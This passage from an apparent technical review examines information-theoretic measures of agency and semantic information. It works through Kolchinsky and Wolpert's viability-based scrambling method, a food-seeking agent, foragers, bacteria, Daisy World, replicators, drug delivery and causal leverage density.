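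The preprint also reports simulations of small patterns in all their possible surroundings, between about one million and 17 million for each pattern, to find surroundings in which a different pattern would have made a different transition. For one of the glider's two changes of shape, there was an alternative in only 32 of 32,800 cases, which gives an entropy of 0.011 bits. The entropy for the other change was 0.065 bits.

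By this test, a glider's surroundings almost completely determine its pattern, because the simulations give equal weight to every arrangement of the surrounding cells and very few arrangements are compatible with more than one pattern. By Biehl and Polani's definition, however, a glider acts at every step as it crosses an empty grid, since the definition requires only one alternative and empty space allows one.

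The system had more influence than its surroundings in only one transition, the change from an L-shaped pattern to a blinker, which is a row of three cells that switches between horizontal and vertical. Even a high score would be hard to interpret as agency because, as *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* acknowledges, a system that always responded automatically would have no decisions to make.

### Choosing the boundary with the most semantic information

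Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest finding the boundary with semantic information, the information about its environment that a system needs to stay in existence. This might be a better guide than a score that measures self-prediction. The analyst would look for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that maximize semantic information, and the more of it a system had, the more it would count as an agent.

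The starting distribution specifies how often each combination of system and environment occurs at the beginning. The best starting distribution shows which surroundings the system is suited to. For a bird that remembers where it hid its food, this distribution would presumably pair each set of memories with the forest they describe. The timescale matters because information affects survival only over certain periods. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the range at about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

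Searching for the boundary with semantic information would take much more work than searching with Aut*, which analysts can calculate for every boundary from the same set of records. For semantic information, they also need to know what would have happened if they had scrambled the system's information about its environment. They have to try many partial scramblings to find how much of that information the system could lose without harm, then repeat the process for every boundary, timescale and starting distribution.

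Boundaries that can follow a glider add many more candidates. A 10-by-10 grid has 400 cell values over four steps, and there are more than 10^120 ways to choose which of them belong to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed the search in 2018 but left it for future work, along with the question of which version of their measure would be best for finding agents.

### Whether a search can fail to find an agent

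Some boundary always has the highest score, even in a grid full of noise, so the highest score alone doesn't show that a boundary encloses an agent. With 10^30 candidates and limited data, that score could also be high by chance. The analyst can compare it with the scores of other boundaries, and with the best score in a similar system that should contain no individuals.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) used the organismal score to make both comparisons. They simulated an ecosystem with 1,024 possible species, in which species help or harm each other and offspring can mutate into other species. For groups of one to 15 species, they measured how well the group's current population sizes predicted its next ones, then divided by the number of species. Because of this division, grouping unrelated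 species does not raise the score per species. Likewise, two distant gliders would score 2 bits each whether or not the analyst grouped them.

At mutation rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species scored highest on average. The best size fell to three species at 0.04 and to one at slightly higher rates. Above about 0.05 no population was stable and the scores fell to zero, so a search can fail to find any individuals. Rajpal and colleagues also ran a version in which every species affected every other equally, and found no organisation beyond pairs. This suggests that the larger groups in the main simulations came from the pattern of interactions and not from the method.

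These results are averages over a sample of groups at each size, so they show the scale at which individuality is strongest, not the boundary of any particular individual. Rajpal and colleagues add that comparing scores between datasets will require better ways of adjusting the scores.

Dividing by size is also only one possible correction, and it favours small systems that store a lot of information for their size. A glider's 2 bits over the nine cells of its block come to 0.22 bits per cell, whereas the one-bit system that merely keeps its state scores a full bit. Without the correction, the glider scores higher, with 2 bits to 1. Analysts therefore need to choose the correction before they see the scores, so that they can't pick one that puts a particular system first.

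## Measuring the information a system needs to stay viable

Unlike the scores so far, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on whether a system survives. They scramble the information a system has about its environment, in a thought experiment or a calculation, and see whether the system lasts as long as before. They call any statistical correlation between system and environment syntactic information, and the part of it that the system needs to survive semantic information.

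A researcher has to choose a viability function V, as well as the boundary, the timescale τ and the starting distribution p(x_0, e_0). V measures how well the system is staying in existence at time τ. The starting distribution has to cover a population of cases, such as many birds in many forests, because a single bird in a single forest has no correlations to scramble.

### Choosing a viability function

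Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ)

The reason is that living things occupy a tiny fraction of the arrangements their atoms could take. For the bacterium *E. coli*, they cite an estimate that possible arrangements outnumber living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. If a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread thinly over many states, so little of it can fall on the few that are viable. Where N is the number of possible states and A the number of viable ones, they derive an approximate upper limit:

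p(viable) ≤ (log₂ N − H(X)) / (log₂ N − log₂ A)

For example, suppose a system has 2^1000 possible states, of which 2^100 are viable. If its entropy is 550 bits, the probability that it is viable is at most about 450/900, or one half.

Researchers can use negative entropy without knowing which states are viable. Entropy also has well-understood links to heat and work, so they can compare the benefit of information with the energy needed to acquire it.

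Negative entropy is an imperfect measure of viability because low entropy is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. A population whose members all ended up in the same dead state would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well without remaining the same kind of thing. Harmless variety also lowers the score. If well-fed birds spread out over more of a forest, the entropy of their positions rises and V falls, although no bird is worse off.

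The probability of being in a viable set of states avoids these problems:

V = p(X_τ ∈ viable set)

This is close to the ordinary meaning of survival and to Ashby's account of essential variables. But someone has to specify the set, which is extremely difficult for a real bacterium. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes the same requirement. It also widens the definition of semantic information to cover whatever a system needs to achieve its goal or maintain its existence, so assigned goals count again. Specifying the set is not difficult in a simulation, because the modeller defines death. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) measure viability by the expected lifetime of a simulated forager that dies when its fuel runs out.

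A third option is the distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state into which dead matter eventually settles. With π as the equilibrium distribution, the distance is

V = Σ p(x_τ) ln [ p(x_τ) / π(x_τ) ]

This quantity is proportional to the work someone could extract by letting the system relax to equilibrium with a single heat bath. But a system in contact with its environment may have no equilibrium distribution. Bénard cells, the rolling currents in a layer of fluid heated from below, settle into a steady state in which heat keeps flowing. A researcher could measure the strength of such flows instead, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that it has no clear relationship to how well a system maintains itself. For example, flows are stronger in a burning house than in an occupied one.

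Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function from outside, whereas Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, attribute viability to the dynamics. Both are partly right, because the dynamics determine how long a system stays in a given set of states, but the scientist decides which set counts as existing. For example, someone studying caterpillars has to decide whether a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly has survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert hope that researchers may eventually derive the viability function from the states into which the dynamics settle, which would remove some of the scientist's freedom to choose it.

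### Scrambling everything

With the choices made, the researcher runs the dynamics from the actual starting distribution and calculates V at time τ. The second run begins from a scrambled start:

p(x_0, e_0) → p(x_0) p(e_0)

This pairs each system with an environment drawn at random from the same population, while the dynamics stay the same. The difference between the two runs is the viability value of the information:

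ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Over a year, this value is near zero for the rocks in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's earlier example and high for the birds that hide food. Their third example is a hurricane, which, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy from the warm ocean. But moving hurricanes to other warm parts of the Caribbean would leave them in much the same condition an hour later, so their value is also low. Bartlett and colleagues use hurricanes to make the same point, that a system may be able to hold itself far from equilibrium without semantic information.

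These results depend heavily on the settings. Over an hour, the birds' value would also be close to zero, because a bird takes longer than that to starve. The hurricanes' low value depends on a starting distribution in which all the surroundings are warm ocean. Suppose instead that the system is a patch of air, and that half the patches are hurricanes over warm sea and half are calm air over land. Let V be the probability that a patch contains a hurricane three days later. Scrambling moves half the hurricanes over land, where they weaken, and few of the calm patches it moves out to sea would become hurricanes within three days. Scrambling therefore lowers V, and the value is clearly positive even though the physics of hurricanes is the same.

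Scrambling can also harm a system in ways unrelated to the loss of information. A bird might die from the stress of being moved, so an experimenter would need a control group of birds that are caught and then released in their home forests. Kolchinsky and Wolpert raise a similar problem in physics. If a system and its environment interact strongly, breaking the correlation between them could add or remove a large amount of energy. They leave interventions that control for this to future work.

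### Scrambling selectively

The value of information does not show how much of the information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a system that needs food, which is in one of two places. The system starts with 1 bit about where the food is and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its viability. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits, so the drop in viability could have come from losing any of them.

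They therefore scramble by degrees, using a coarse-graining function φ that sorts the environment's states into groups. The system keeps its information about which group the environment is in and loses its information about which member of the group it is:

p_φ(x_0 | e_0) = p(x_0 | φ(e_0))

An experimenter might sort the birds' forests into pine and oak, then move each bird to a random forest of the same type. The birds' memories would still match the type of tree, but nothing more specific. Treating every forest as its own group changes nothing, while putting all the forests in one group scrambles the birds fully. In general, the information that remains is I(X_0; φ(E_0)).

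The researcher runs the dynamics for every possible grouping and records the information kept and the viability at time τ. The best viability at each level of information forms the information/viability curve. The amount of semantic information is the least information at which viability is the same as in the actual run:

S = min I(X_0; φ(E_0)), over groupings φ with V_φ = V(actual)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the grouping that achieves this the optimal intervention. Semantic efficiency is the fraction of the original information that it keeps:

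η = S / I(X_0; E_0)

It lies between 0 and 1. For the system with 1,001 bits it is about 0.001.

The optimal intervention also defines what a particular state of the system means. The semantic content of x_0 is p_opt(e_0 | x_0), the probability of each environment given that state, after the intervention removes irrelevant correlations. This content may not be unique. If an animal has information about two equally good food sources but time to reach only one, either piece of information is enough. Two different interventions are then optimal, and each gives the animal's memory a different content.

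Because viability must stay exactly the same, a bit that changes the chance of survival by one in a trillion counts as much towards S as a bit on which survival depends. In practice a researcher needs a tolerance, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert round viability and information to five decimal places. Benefits and harms can also cancel. Suppose a moth has information about the positions of flowers and candles and flies towards both. If deaths from candles exactly offset the benefit of the flowers, full scrambling leaves viability unchanged, and S is zero even though both kinds of information matter.

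### The food-seeking agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate the whole procedure on an agent in a row of five locations. One unit of food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts at location 3 with a target stored in its memory, which is always the food's true location. At each step the agent moves towards its target, and it eats if it is within one location of the food. Its satiation level starts at 5, falls by one at each step without food, and returns to 5 when it eats. If the level reaches zero, the agent dies, with almost no chance of recovery.

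The viability function is negative entropy. The dead state has an internal entropy of 100 bits and living states have none, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. The timescale is five steps.

The target identifies one of five equally likely locations, so the mutual information at the start is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Not all of this is useful. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it without moving, so it makes no difference which of the three the target names. If the food is at 1 or 5, the agent must walk in the right direction. The optimal intervention therefore uses the groups {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Since the target always identifies the correct group, the information kept is the entropy of the groups:

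S = −(1/5) log₂(1/5) − (3/5) log₂(3/5) − (1/5) log₂(1/5)
= 0.464 + 0.442 + 0.464
= 1.37 bits

The semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

The semantic content follows from the same groups. A target of 1 means the food is at location 1, which provides log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A target of 2 means only that the food is at location 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, which provides log₂(5/3) = 0.74 bits. Averaging over the five targets gives 1.37 bits again.

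Fully scrambling the target lowers viability by about 22.1 bits. A hand calculation gives a similar figure. With a random target, an agent whose food is at location 1 reaches it only if the target is 1 or 2, and an agent whose food is at location 5 reaches it only if the target is 4 or 5. The food is at one of these ends two times in five, so scrambling starves an extra 2/5 × 3/5, or 24%, of agents. Each death adds about 100 bits of entropy, which suggests an average loss of about 24 bits. The exact figure is somewhat lower, presumably because the food has a small chance of decaying before the agent reaches it.

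If we again ignore decay, the same reasoning gives the approximate shape of the whole curve. Each row shows the best grouping for a given amount of information.

| Groups of food locations | Information kept (bits) | Extra agents that starve |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 2.32 | 0% |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4}, {5} | 1.37 | 0% |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} | 0.97 | 7% |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 0.72 | 10% |
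| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 0 | 24% |

Five locations have only 52 possible groupings, so a computer can try them all. Twenty locations have more than 50 trillion.

This agent needs 1.37 bits, given how it uses its memory. A differently designed agent could survive as often with less information. It could go left if the food is at 1, go right if the food is at 5, and toss a coin otherwise. The direction it chose would carry only 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 bits about the food's location. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's procedure can't find this solution because it reshuffles the agent's existing targets without changing how the agent acts on them.

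### What a bit costs and what it is worth

Acquiring information takes energy. According to Landauer's principle, lowering a system's entropy by one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Establishing one bit of correlation between a system and its environment takes at least that much work, if the energy of their interaction is negligible.

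The benefit of a bit can far exceed the minimum energy it requires. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules, in one of two places, and a system with time to visit only one. Without the bit that identifies the right place, the system misses the hamburger half the time, losing 500,000 joules on average. That is more than 10^26 times the minimum energy for the bit. *When is a bit worth much more than kT ln2?* (2017) makes a similar calculation for knowing which box holds an apple, and finds a value of about 10^25 times the minimum.

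The thermodynamic multiplier compares the benefit of a system's information with this minimum cost, with both in bits of entropy:

κ = ΔV / I(X_0; E_0)

For the food-seeking agent, the multiplier is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5, so the benefit of the information is about 9.5 times the minimum work needed to acquire it. The multiplier also equals η × ΔV/S. If two systems benefit equally from each semantic bit, the one with the larger share of useless information has the lower multiplier.

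Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that κ is calculated from the theoretical minimum energy needed, not the energy the system actually uses. The actual amount may be higher, or the energy may come from something else, such as an experimenter who sets up the starting conditions. They suggest using the actual amount where researchers can measure it, for instance by counting the molecules of ATP, a cell's chemical fuel, that a measurement uses up.

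The figure of 9.5 also depends on the entropy assigned to death. If the dead state had 1,000 bits instead of 100, the value of information and the multiplier would both be about ten times larger. The amount of semantic information, S, would still be 1.37 bits, because the same distinctions would matter. S is therefore safer to compare across models that define death differently, but it doesn't measure how much viability the system would lose without the information.

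### When information does harm

In a second version of the model, the agent moves away from its target until it reaches the end of the row. Its information about the food is still perfect, but when the food is at one of the ends, it always walks the wrong way. Scrambling the target now helps, because a random target can send the agent towards the food. Assuming an agent stays put when its target is its own location, this happens two times in five when the food is distant, which saves about 16% of agents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert report a value of information of about −13.7 bits and a multiplier of about −5.9.

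The amount of semantic information is 1.37 bits and the efficiency about 0.6, exactly as for the agent that seeks food. Both numbers count the bits that affect survival, whether they help or harm it. Ranking systems by S alone would therefore rate an agent that reliably starves itself the same as one that reliably feeds itself. The proposal to find agents by maximising semantic information has the same problem, because a search using S could settle on a system that its own information is destroying, while a search using ΔV would not.

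Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it a strength of their theory that information can have negative value. Philosophers generally expect meaningful information to be capable of being wrong, and a system whose information lowers its viability seems to misrepresent the world. But in the case of the agent that avoids food, the target is always correct, and the mistake is in how the agent uses it.

The calculation can't distinguish acting wrongly on correct information from acting on a false belief. One bacterium might detect food on the left and swim right. Another, with its sensor wired backwards, might register the same food as being on the right and swim right. Both swim away from the food, and in both the internal state is perfectly correlated with the food's location. Relabelling a system's internal states doesn't change any of the numbers, so the two bacteria get identical scores. Kolchinsky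 and Wolpert see an advantage in not having to say what representations a system uses, but this also means that a negative value can't be read as a false belief.

### Information gathered along the way

The discussion so far concerns stored semantic information, which a system has at the start. A bacterium following a chemical trail to food may start with none and pick up what it needs as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observed semantic information, which replaces the initial mutual information with the total transfer entropy from environment to system over the run.

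The starting distribution now stays intact and the scrambling happens at every step. The system responds to the group its environment is in, instead of the environment's exact state:

p_φ(x_{t+1} | x_t, e_t) = p_φ(x_{t+1} | x_t, φ(e_t))

The rule by which the environment responds to the system doesn't change, so the intervention affects the flow of information in one direction only. As before, the researcher looks for the grouping that keeps viability the same with the least information:

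S_obs = min Σ I_φ(X_{t+1}; E_t | X_t), over groupings φ with V_φ = V(actual)

The sum runs from t = 0 to τ − 1. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system with no initial information detects the right one in its first step. Full scrambling makes the detector indicate each place half the time, wherever the food is. The system then finds the food half as often, so the detection provided 1 bit of observed semantic information. The system's stored semantic information is zero.

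Most physical objects take in some transfer entropy without observing anything in this sense. A rock's temperature follows the weather, but almost none of this information affects how long the rock lasts.

Whether information counts as stored or observed can depend on when the run starts. If it starts after the birds have hidden their food, their memories are stored information. Starting a day earlier makes the same memories observed information, because the birds acquire them during the run. The definition also applies one grouping to all the steps. A distinction that matters only at the first step must therefore be kept at every step, and the transfer entropy it allows at later steps adds to the total even if it no longer affects survival.

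Neither version covers all the information that can keep a system alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the person is the system and the device is part of the environment, the vital information flows from system to environment. They suggest the same method would work with the transfer entropy in that direction, or with information passing between parts of the system, as when a body regulates its temperature.

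### Meaning without a history

Teleosemantics, the evolutionary theory of meaning behind the example of the frog and the fly, instead relies on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the theory's supporters usually take a trait's function to be whatever past selection favoured it for. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping helped its owner's ancestors to reproduce. This gives the theory a clear account of error. When a frog snaps at a dark pellet, its visual state is wrong because it still means "fly".

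In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory, the semantic content of a frog's visual state depends on the starting distribution. Suppose a researcher keeps frogs in tanks where the only dark spots are pellets with no food value. The starting distribution then contains no flies, and if catching pellets doesn't affect survival, the frog's information about them isn't semantic. A teleosemanticist would say the frog is making a mistake, but in this theory the frog has correct information that doesn't help it survive.

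The two theories also disagree about copies. If a laboratory built an exact duplicate of a food-hiding bird, memories included, and released it in the same forest, the duplicate would find the food as easily as the original. Its information would therefore be just as semantic by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. On the standard teleosemantic view, the duplicate's memories might have no content, because they have no history of selection. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, writes that these theories are controversial because they make present thoughts depend on past history, and that their ability to explain error is an advantage over rival theories.

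The approaches differ less over machines, because some supporters of teleosemantics count learning as a form of selection. On that view, a robot that learned by trial and error might have functions, though a newly made protocell would not. Other researchers want to combine the approaches. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* adopts Kolchinsky and Wolpert's formulas but places them in an evolutionary framework.

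Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, had already made a proposal of this kind, based on an early version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model. Rovelli treats an organism as dead once its entropy passes a threshold. If P is the probability that this has happened by a given time, and P̃ is the same probability after erasing a correlation between organism and environment, the significance of the correlation is

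M = P̃ − P

M equals the value of information when the viability function is the probability of being below the threshold. If a bacterium that detects food always survives and one that swims at random survives half the time, M is 0.5. The paper's title mentions evolution, which explains why organisms came to have useful correlations but doesn't appear in the formula.

Rovelli differs from Kolchinsky and Wolpert on information that isn't currently useful. When food is plentiful, a bacterium survives whichever way it swims, so M is zero. Rovelli still calls the correlation meaningful, though only indirectly, because it could affect survival in other circumstances. He puts reading a newspaper in the same category, since it rarely saves anyone's life but may lead to information that does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure gives zero in the plentiful environment, and a researcher who wants to include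 times of shortage has to put them in the starting distribution. Their version is stricter and easier to calculate, while Rovelli's indirect category is hard to limit because almost any correlation could be useful somewhere.

Krzanowski (2020), in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, objects to the word "meaning". He argues that if any response that aids survival creates meaning, then plants and single cells create it too, and the term no longer refers to what people have in mind when they discuss the meaning of a sentence. Rovelli claims only to have found the first link in a chain from physics to minds, with brains, language and society still to be added. The disagreement doesn't affect the calculations, because every number above would be the same if the quantity were called "survival-relevant information".

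## Applying the viability measure to larger systems

The food-seeking agent's five locations can be grouped in 52 ways, but ten states can be grouped in 115,975. An environment with four yes-or-no features has 16 states and more than 10 billion groupings, so trying every grouping is impossible for almost any realistic system.

Researchers have picked one kind of interference that they can increase gradually, such as sensor noise, instead of testing every way of scrambling the information. They measure survival at each level of interference and look for the point where losing more information starts to reduce survival. This takes far fewer runs, but it gives only an upper limit on the information the system needs, because another way of scrambling might preserve survival with less information.

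### A forager with a noisy sensor

Sowinski and colleagues took this approach with their simulated forager, which moves at constant speed across a square field where food appears at random and decays. The forager collects any food within a distance of 1 and senses food within a distance of 4. When it senses food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in a straight line until it collects something. It burns fuel at a constant rate, and each item of food restores a tenth of a tank. Viability is the expected lifetime, measured in multiples of the time a full tank lasts.

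In the main simulations, the field was 100 units wide and held about 1,000 items of food. The forager started with half a tank and could travel 20 units on a full one. The interference was a random error in the direction it chose after sensing food. At noise level η, the error could be anything up to 180° × η either way, so each detection gave the forager this much information about the food's direction:

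T = log₂(1/η)

At η = 1, every direction is equally likely and T is zero. Each halving of η adds one bit to T, so T would be infinite for a perfect sensor.

As the noise increased from zero, the expected lifetime hardly changed at first, then fell steeply. Sowinski and colleagues call the flat part a viability plateau and its edge the semantic threshold. The forager starts to miss some targets at this threshold. Food at the limit of sensing range is 4 units away and the forager can reach 1 unit to either side of its path, so it always collects the food if its error is below arcsin(1/4), or about 14.5°. This corresponds to η = 0.08 and T = 3.64 bits, which agrees with the simulations.

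Runs on the plateau averaged about 750 time steps, or 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. A formula in the paper gives an expected lifetime of 0.83 times the duration of a full tank for a forager with no information about direction.

Viability falls slightly along the plateau, because a forager that aims slightly wrong has to travel further. At the threshold, it travels 3.17 units on average to collect food at the limit of its range, instead of 3. Sowinski and colleagues derive a lower limit on viability along the plateau, which allows a loss of about 4% at this point. If no loss were allowed, the forager would need infinitely many bits, since any noise shortens its life a little. The 3.64 bits describe a single detection, so they can't be compared with the food-seeking agent's 1.37 bits, which cover everything that agent knew at the start.

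The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed, used other percentiles of its lifetime, or had it search by random walks. This is unsurprising, because the formula for the threshold contains only the ratio of collecting range to sensing range, and every version of the forager moved in a straight line once it had sensed food. At the lowest speeds, the forager died early however good its sensor was, yet the threshold was still 3.64 bits. The threshold therefore doesn't show how much difference the information makes to survival. Sowinski and colleagues measure that with viability per bit, the slope of the curve, which peaks near the threshold.

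Even this simplified method took about 8,000 core-hours, or 11 months on a single processor core, because the researchers ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. They kept the information calculation manageable by ignoring all food except the nearest item.

### Bacteria with limited senses

In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that the forager model is oversimplified because the agent always knows exactly where the nearest food is. They simulated a bacterium that can't sense direction but counts the nutrients immediately around it, up to nine. If it finds some and the count has not fallen since the last step, it keeps moving in a straight line. Otherwise it moves in a random direction. It starves after 20 steps without food.

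Brand and colleagues intervened by limiting how high the bacterium could count. Survival barely fell as the limit dropped from nine to four, but fell considerably at lower limits. They defined semantic information as the smallest transfer entropy that kept survival within 10% of normal. A limit of three was enough when food was scarce, but the bacterium needed four when food was more plentiful, because a bacterium that can count only to three then reaches its limit in too many places to tell which way the food is increasing.

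When food was scarce, survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy, with no clear plateau, so the threshold in that case depends mainly on the 10% tolerance. A stricter tolerance would presumably raise it. In richer environments, survival levelled off once the bacterium had enough information.

The 10-by-10 grid allows more than 10^30 arrangements of food, far too many to estimate their probabilities from 20,000 runs. Brand and colleagues therefore treated each arrangement as a mixture of arrangements with one item each. This leaves 100 possible positions but discards any information in how the items are arranged relative to each other.

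### A planet of daisies

Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) applied the idea to a planet in *Exo-Daisy World*. They started from Daisy World, a 1983 model by Andrew Watson and James Lovelock in which black daisies warm a planet by absorbing light and white daisies cool it by reflecting light. As the planet's star brightens, the mix of daisies shifts, which keeps the temperature close to what suits them. Their version adds random changes in the star's brightness. The system X is the two daisy populations, the environment E is the temperature and the star's brightness, and viability is the expected share of habitable land that daisies cover.

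The researchers simulated 51,200 combinations of average brightness and temperature tolerance, with 500 copies of the planet for each. Most combinations fell into two clusters, one with high viability and high mutual information between daisies and environment, and one with low values of both. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 bits of mutual information and again at about 3.5 bits, out of a maximum of about 4.64. The exact values depend on how the researchers binned the measurements.

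Sowinski and colleagues suggest that the higher value could be the information needed to establish life on the planet and the lower value the information needed to sustain it. But every copy started with daisies on all the habitable land, so the simulations didn't test whether a small population could establish itself.

Bartlett and colleagues also left out the scrambling because trying all the interventions was infeasible, so they do not claim a strict semantic threshold. Without scrambling, we can't tell whether the daisies needed the information. If they have died out on every copy of a planet, their mutual information with the environment must be zero, because a population that is always zero can't vary with anything. The low cluster would therefore appear even if information did nothing for survival. The daisies' curve also compares different planets, whereas the forager's curve compares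 the same forager with different amounts of noise. Bartlett and colleagues nevertheless describe the two results as similar thresholds.

Another result has firmer causal support because it comes from comparing planets with and without daisies. Where viability was above 0.7, the daisies mostly weakened the correlation between the star's brightness and the planet's temperature, as we would expect if they regulate the temperature. But this comparison measures the daisies' effect on their environment, not the information they need about it.

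### Synthetic cells and replicating molecules

Synthetic cells are simple cell-like structures that researchers assemble from chemical parts. According to Sowinski and colleagues, a short 2023 study of these cells was the only application of the framework before the forager model. The aim is to design cells that detect signals from a tumour and make a drug in response, and the semantic information is the amount of information a cell needs for this task. Brand and colleagues point out that the study leaves out the cell's ongoing exchange of information with its surroundings. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) describes a recent talk in which Maurizio Magarini, one of the study's researchers, still measured viability as negative entropy. A cell could do well on this measure without making any of the drug, so its viability and its usefulness need separate measurements.

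Bartlett and colleagues propose an experiment with even simpler systems, molecules that copy themselves. It is based on a model in *Information bounds production in replicator systems* (Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues, 2025). Two kinds of molecule compete for the same building blocks in a flow reactor, a vessel that liquid flows through. Weak light favours one kind and strong light the other. Between periods of light, the experimenter stops the flow and keeps the reactor dark while the molecules slowly convert from one kind to the other.

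If the dark period is short enough, the mixture still reflects the last light condition when the light returns. The mixture then works as a memory. When light conditions tend to repeat, this memory gives the right molecule a head start. Piñero and colleagues measure the benefit as productivity, the average rate at which the molecules flow out of the reactor. The most that memory can add is

gain = Ω × I(R; previous light)

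where R is the kind of molecule that the next light condition favours, and Ω converts information into output. In one simulated case the information was about 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits, and information changed productivity by only a few percent.

When the light tended to alternate, the memory still carried information about what came next, but it lowered productivity. The mixture could favour only the molecule that had just done well, which was usually the wrong one for the next light condition. An experimenter could test for both effects by shuffling the light conditions while keeping their proportions the same. If the memory is useful, shuffling should lower productivity.

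Chemists have already made light-driven replicators of this kind, and *Darwinian Evolution Emerges in Synthetic Chemical Systems* describes running such molecules in a real flow reactor. However, the proposed experiment would need shorter dark periods than the model's, which last 20,000 time units of 16.7 hours each, or about 38 years. Faster conversion between the two kinds would allow this, and experimental data suggest that real conversion is at least 50 times faster than the model assumes. But conversion that fast would also interfere with the competition in the light, and the model assumes that it doesn't.

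None of these works reports a laboratory measurement of semantic information. Bartlett and colleagues present flow reactors, synthetic cells and self-propelled particles as platforms for future experiments. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses the idea only conceptually, to help identify which parts of a system's internal structure matter.

### Drug delivery

In *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, the system is a cancer cell and the environment is the concentration of drug particles around it. The viability function is a standard dose-response curve:

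V = 1 / (1 + (C/C_half)^10)

C is the amount of drug inside a cell, and C_half is the amount that halves the cell's viability. The information measure is channel capacity, the most information per second that the release of particles could convey to the cell.

The researchers want the cell's viability to be as low as possible. They define semantic information as the smallest capacity at which viability is within 0.01 of the lowest value they reached. When they varied the release rate between 1,000 and 4,000 particles per second, semantic information was 2.135 bits per second, at a release rate of about 2,909 particles per second. Increasing the release rate from there to 4,000 used 37% more drug and lowered viability by only 0.01.

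This no longer measures self-maintenance. The goal belongs to the doctors, and achieving it kills the system. The interventions also change the dose or the properties of the drug instead of scrambling correlations between the cell and its surroundings. The result could help a designer avoid wasting drug, but the information calculation adds little, because the designer could find the same release rate from the dose-response curve alone, at the point where more drug stops making a difference.

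### Replacing viability with any change in the future

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) drops the viability function and instead proposes scrambling some information and measuring how much the future changes. A neural network contains information that affects what happens, but it has no obvious equivalent of staying alive. Bartlett also cites the Buddha's teachings, which changed the world but had little to do with how long he lived.

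Let p be the probability distribution over the system's states at time τ in the ordinary case, p̂ the same distribution after scrambling, and m the average of the two. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ p̂ log₂(p̂/m)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. Causal leverage density is this difference divided by Ω_scr, the number of bits scrambled:

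χ = D / Ω_scr

A researcher could scramble some of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and compare the outputs before and after. Small numerical examples show how the measure behaves, though Bartlett doesn't work through any.

Suppose a bacterium has one bit of information about whether food is on its left or right, and always swims to the food. It always survives, but with the bit scrambled it survives half the time. If we compare only whether it is alive at the end, D is 0.311 bits and χ is 0.311. If another bacterium always swims away from the food and dies, scrambling its bit saves it half the time, and χ is again 0.311. The value of information from the previous section would be +0.5 for the first bacterium and −0.5 for the second, but causal leverage density has no sign, so it can be the same for information that supports a system and information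 that harms it. Similarly, a network that detects tumours and one trained to miss them could get the same score.

The measure also doesn't account for how important the change is. A bit that determines which of two shelves a cup ends up on can score as high as one that determines whether a pandemic happens. Since D can't exceed 1 bit, scrambling a million bits at once can't score more than one millionth, even if it kills the organism.

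Information can even get a high score without causing anything. Two coins in separate drawers could both show heads or both show tails, with equal probability. Scrambling makes them independent. If nobody touches them afterwards, they still differ from the unscrambled coins only in that they don't always match. But comparing the final states with and without scrambling gives a χ of 0.311, the same as for the bit that keeps the bacterium alive.

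Bartlett suggests that researchers who can't intervene on a system could use existing data from different instances of it. But those instances may differ in other ways too, which again makes it hard to separate causes from correlations.

Researchers can avoid the result with the coins by leaving the scrambled variables out of the comparison. But to distinguish help from harm, they have to say which futures are better for the system, and that was the purpose of the viability function.

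## Measuring the information a goal requires

Once someone has specified which futures are better, a researcher can ask how much information it takes to reach them. The food-seeking agent's 1.37 bits depended on its design, and a different design could have worked with 0.4 bits. Relevant information is calculated by searching over every possible way of acting, so it describes the task rather than a particular agent.

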